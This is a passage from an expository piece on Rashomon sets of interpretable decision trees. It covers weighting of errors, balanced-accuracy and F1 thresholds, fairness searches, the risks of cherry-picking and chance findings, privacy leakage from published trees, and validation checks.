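Wang and colleagues loaded 1,365 COMPAS trees, enumerated with λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05. Every tree included a question about prior crimes, and more than half had one at the root. Only 33 trees used neither age nor sex. For Car Evaluation, all 911 trees had either the number of passengers or the safety score at the root.

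The size of a segment is a poor measure of importance because it includes duplicate trees. The paper treats the root as the most powerful question in a tree, but one version of "F" has H at its root even though the result of H doesn't affect the prediction. Leaving out age and sex doesn't make a tree fair, since other variables may be correlated with them. The 33 trees are candidates for a fairness test.

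There is little evidence about how people use the display. The paper reports no user study. It describes a data scientist and an insurance developer who each find a suitable tree, but both are hypothetical. Ecosyste.ms' *timbertrek*, a record of the software's repository, listed 252 downloads in one month in late 2025 and no code changes in the preceding year. Downloads don't show whether anyone chose a better tree. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the display doesn't scale to many variables or levels.

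### Missed illness and false alarms

In the two-test example, all four rules make 18 errors, so the choice depends on which errors are worse. Let r be the harm of missing an ill patient, measured in false alarms. If r = 5, one missed illness is as bad as labelling five healthy people ill.

| Rule | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total harm, r = 0.5 | Total harm, r = 1 | Total harm, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
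| F | 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 54 |
| H | 9 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 54 |
| F and H | 14 | 4 | 11 | 18 | 74 |
| F or H | 4 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 34 |

F-or-H is best when r is above 1, and F-and-H is best when r is below 1. The single-test rules are never the only best choice unless the tests themselves have a cost. F-or-H gives test H to the 50 patients with a negative F. Compared with "F", it prevents 5 missed illnesses and causes 5 more false alarms. If one test costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, the 50 extra tests cost as much as 5 false alarms, so F-or-H is better than "F" only if r is above 2.

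If r is above 9, none of the 18 trees is the best choice. Labelling everyone ill causes 50 false alarms and misses nobody, while F-or-H has a total harm of 4r + 14, which is more than 50. Labelling everyone ill is not on the clinic's list because a single-leaf tree is far above the threshold.

When r is large, it is better to account for it in the data before listing the trees. With r = 5, the clinic can count each ill patient five times. The harm is then 34 for F-or-H and 54 for "F", out of a total weight of 300. With λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.10, the new list has four trees, and all of them compute F-or-H.

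### Balanced accuracy and F1

The same problem arises when one label is rare. If 90% of patients are healthy, a tree that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate and useless. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving both groups equal weight. If FPR is the share of healthy patients labelled ill and FNR the share of ill patients missed, the balanced objective is

(FPR + FNR)/2 + λ × (number of leaves).

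Xin and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long list based on ordinary accuracy contains every tree that does well on this objective. Let q_max be the share of the more common label, q_min the share of the rarer one, and d the depth limit. Theorem 5.1 says that the list contains every tree with a balanced objective of at most δ if its threshold θ satisfies

θ ≥ min{2 × q_max × δ, q_max + (2δ − 1) × q_min + (1 − 2 × q_min) × λ × 2^d}.

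The first term comes from the following calculation. A tree's error rate is at most q_max × (FPR + FNR). If the tree has L leaves and a balanced objective of at most δ, then FPR + FNR is at most 2(δ − λL). Its ordinary objective is therefore at most 2 × q_max × (δ − λL) + λL, which never exceeds 2 × q_max × δ because q_max is at least one half.

Suppose 90% of patients are healthy, λ = 0.01, the depth limit is 4, and we want every tree with a balanced objective of at most 0.20. The first term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.36 and the second is 0.9 − 0.06 + 0.128 = 0.968, so the threshold must be 0.36, the smaller of the two. A single leaf scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, less than a third of the threshold.

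The theorem is correct, but this threshold excludes none of the trees the program can build, so the user would have to list them all. TreeFARMS gives each leaf its more common label, so none of its trees makes more errors than a single leaf. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so its objective is at most 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26.

Even that list would lack some good trees. In a leaf where 20% of patients are ill, the label "ill" gives higher balanced accuracy, because 20% is twice the overall rate. TreeFARMS would label the leaf "healthy". Counting each ill patient nine times solves both problems. The two groups then have equal weight, so the ordinary error rate equals (FPR + FNR)/2, and each leaf gets the label that maximises balanced accuracy.

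F1, another common measure for rare labels, combines the share of ill patients whom the tree finds with the share of its "ill" labels that are correct. Its loss, 1 − F1, is

(false alarms + missed patients) / (2 × ill patients + false alarms − missed patients).

In the two-test example, the F1 loss is 18/100 = 0.18 for "F" and "H", 18/90 = 0.20 for F-and-H, and 18/110 ≈ 0.164 for F-or-H. The loss is therefore lowest for F-or-H, although all four rules make the same number of errors.

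Theorem 5.2 gives the corresponding threshold for the F1 loss plus the leaf penalty. With q⁺ as the share of ill patients and m = λ × 2^d as the largest possible leaf penalty, it is enough that

θ ≥ max{2q⁺δ/(1 − δ), 2q⁺(δ − m)/(1 − δ + m) + m}.

The theorem also has an alternative bound that is sometimes lower. For the two-test example with δ = 0.20, the formula gives max{0.25, 0.23} = 0.25. Raising the threshold from 0.22 to 0.25 adds no trees, so the 18 trees already include every tree with an F1 objective of at most 0.20. The four trees within that limit are "F", "H" and the two three-leaf versions of F-or-H. For the data with 90% healthy patients, the same δ requires a threshold of about 0.17, which is much lower than for balanced accuracy but still more than 50% above the score of a single leaf.

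Changing the measure doesn't always change the best tree. Xin and colleagues found that the same tree was best for both accuracy and balanced accuracy on breast cancer data. On a survey about coupons for cheap restaurants, the most accurate tree had two leaves, while the best tree for balanced accuracy had three.

### Searching for a fairer tree

Arslan and colleagues used SORTD to look for trees that are accurate and fair. They measured fairness by equality of opportunity, which compares the share of truly positive cases that the tree labels positive in each of two groups. If a tree identifies 80% of the qualified men and 73% of the qualified women, the gap is 7 percentage points.

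The comparison covered the ten million best trees for each of three data sets, with a depth limit of 4 and λ = 0.001. On Bank Marketing, one tree had no gap between marital-status groups. On Adult, an income data set, every tree had a gap of at least 2% between men and women. On COMPAS, the smallest gap between racial groups was 2.5%, and the tree with that gap was only 0.5% less accurate than one with a gap of 7%.

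Ten million trees may still cover only a narrow range of objectives. In another experiment, with a depth limit of 3 and λ = 0.01, SORTD produced trees in batches of 100,000 until one had a gap of at most 1%. It found such a tree on Adult in about a second. When fewer trees are possible, the same number of them covers a wider range of objectives. A gap of 1% is also easy to achieve on its own, since a single leaf treats both groups identically and always has a gap of zero.

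SORTD lists trees in order of their objective, so the first one that meets the fairness limit has the best objective of all the fair trees it can list. STreeD can search for a fair tree directly. On German credit data, SORTD took 3 seconds and STreeD took 32, but on Dutch census data, SORTD took 79 seconds and STreeD took 9. STreeD also considers both labels for each leaf, so it can find fair trees that SORTD's default settings omit. Listing is most useful when the user wants to see the trade-off between fairness and the objective, or hasn't yet chosen a fairness measure.

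### The case for giving users a choice

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin and colleagues argue that users can often get a model with the properties they want, such as fairness or a sensible direction of effect, without losing accuracy. Users cannot see this when software returns only one model. A doctor may be unable to state every requirement as a formula in advance, but may recognise an unsuitable tree on seeing it. Xin and colleagues therefore propose listing all acceptable trees and letting the user choose, instead of searching for one optimum.

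Rudin repeated the argument in an August interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She compared the set to a sea, which can hold more interesting fish if it is larger, and said that "there are often models that obey the constraints". She also described her work on New York's power grid, where a complex model had recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could find mistakes in both the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the complex ones. Her experience supports showing models to experts, but it doesn't test whether experts choose well from thousands of them.

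There is some evidence that good choices exist. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* examines whether searching the set is enough to find trees that are fair, stable and robust. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, report that this earlier paper found individual trees that did as well as models trained specifically for such criteria. Rudin's "often" is still right, because the set does not always contain a suitable tree. On Adult, none of the ten million best trees had a gap below 2%, so a user who wanted a smaller gap would have had to accept a worse objective or use another kind of model.

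### Choosing a tree to suit a conclusion

A long list also makes it easier for people to find a tree that supports a conclusion they already want. The trees "F" and "H" are both optimal for the same hundred patients, so the maker of test F could publish "F" as proof that test H is unnecessary, and the maker of H could publish "H" as proof that F is. Xin and colleagues mention that one reason to prefer a tree is that it agrees with a possible causal hypothesis, but a tree chosen for that reason is not evidence for the hypothesis.

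Even without a Rashomon set, an analyst can change the settings of ordinary software until it returns a convenient tree, and readers will never see the others. A complete list of near-optimal trees lets a critic check how typical the published tree is. For example, anyone who presents a COMPAS tree without age or sex can also report that 33 of 1,365 trees used neither. This check works only if the analyst publishes the settings or gives an auditor access to the list. Writing down the criteria for choosing a tree before looking at the trees also helps.

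### Finding a good score by chance

When someone compares thousands of trees on a second criterion, the best score is likely to be partly luck. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 positive cases, and a tree identifies about 70% of them in each group. The measured difference in that rate between the groups then has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 2 percentage points.

Now suppose that 1,000 rules all have a true gap of 5 points. On average, about 21 of them will have a measured gap of less than 1 point in either direction. Choosing one of those would look like a large gain in fairness, but the rule's expected gap on new cases is still 5 points. Good trees tend to make similar errors, so the number of rules with such a small measured gap varies more than it would for independent rules, but the average is the same.

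The remedy is to score the finalists again on cases that weren't used to list or rank them. Some properties don't need this check because they follow from the rules. For example, F-or-H labels every F-positive patient ill, so it can never miss more ill patients than "F" does in any sample. Data are still needed to estimate how many fewer it misses and how many more false alarms it raises.

### Attacks and private data

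Hsu and colleagues studied what happens when someone deliberately alters a tree's inputs, as a loan applicant might after learning which features the lender's tree uses. They changed the data to make the best tree predict wrongly, then tested the other near-optimal trees on the changed data. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's on the original data generally did better.

The error rates of two trees on the altered cases can differ by at most the share of those cases on which the trees disagree. A near-copy of the attacked tree therefore fails in almost the same way. With a varied set of trees, an institution can switch to another tree without training a new one. It can also do this after an accident. For example, if a batch of test F were faulty, the clinic could switch to "H".

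Publishing many trees has a drawback, however, because each one reveals something about the training data. Suppose the clinic publishes "H" with the number of ill and healthy patients in each leaf. Readers learn that 41 of the 50 H-positive patients are ill. If the clinic also publishes the three-leaf version of F-and-H that starts with F, they learn that 36 of the 40 patients with two positive tests are ill. They can then subtract to find that 5 of the 10 patients with only H positive are ill. Together, the two trees reveal all four rows of the original table.

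Hsu and colleagues measured this risk with an existing attack that tries to reconstruct the training data from a collection of trees. They listed trees for samples of 100 cases and gave the attack up to 200 trees. Its reconstructions were more accurate when the trees differed more from one another, so the variety that helps against altered inputs also reveals more data. The samples were small, so the experiment doesn't show how much a hospital with thousands of records would reveal. They also argue that when the data set is large, adding or removing one person hardly changes the set of trees, which makes it harder to tell whether that person's record was included.

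One recommendation is to keep a varied set of trees inside the institution and publish only a few representative ones. This conflicts with the advice to let critics examine the full list. A reasonable compromise is to publish the settings and summary counts and give the full list to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

### Checks before use

The first check uses data that nobody has used to list, filter or rank the trees. It should cover accuracy and the criterion that decided the choice. F-or-H misses 4 of 50 ill patients, or 8%. The standard error of this rate would be 3.8 percentage points in a test group with 50 ill patients and 1.2 points in one with 500. If the tree fails, the clinic needs new test data to check the next tree it picks.

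A tree that will be used elsewhere should be tested on data from there. Hsu and colleagues prove that good trees stay near-optimal if the mix of patients changes slightly and the risk for each combination of features stays the same, but the permitted change is tiny. To guarantee that trees within 0.01 of the best objective stay within 0.02, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two populations must be at most 0.02²/8 = 0.00005. If the share of F-positive patients rises from 50% to 51%, the divergence is about 0.0002, four times the limit.

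The second check is to repeat the whole procedure, from listing and filtering to the final choice, on resampled data. Repeating only the final choice would not show whether the chosen tree can drop off the list. In the two-test example, we can redraw the diagnoses of the 20 patients with exactly one positive test, giving each an even chance of being ill, and leave everyone else unchanged. F-or-H then stays within the tolerance of 0.10 only about 39% of the time, and within the tolerance of 0.22 suggested earlier by sampling error about 69% of the time. A clinic that wants F-or-H because missed illnesses are worse than false alarms should therefore use the wider tolerance or, better, weight the ill patients before listing.

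If different samples lead to different rules, the clinic should check how many patients would get a different diagnosis.

Finally, the clinic should keep a written record that would let someone else repeat the choice. It should include:

- the version of the data, the cut points and any weights
- the program, the leaf penalty, the depth limit and the tolerance, and whether the list is exact or approximate
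- the number of trees and of different rules on the list
- each filter, the reason for it, when the clinic adopted it and how many trees it removed
- the scores of all the finalists, and the reasons for rejecting the ones not chosen
- the results on resampled and test data, including any failed tests.

TimberTrek can store part of this record, since it exports bookmarked trees with their comments. The exported file will include rejected finalists only if users bookmark them too.
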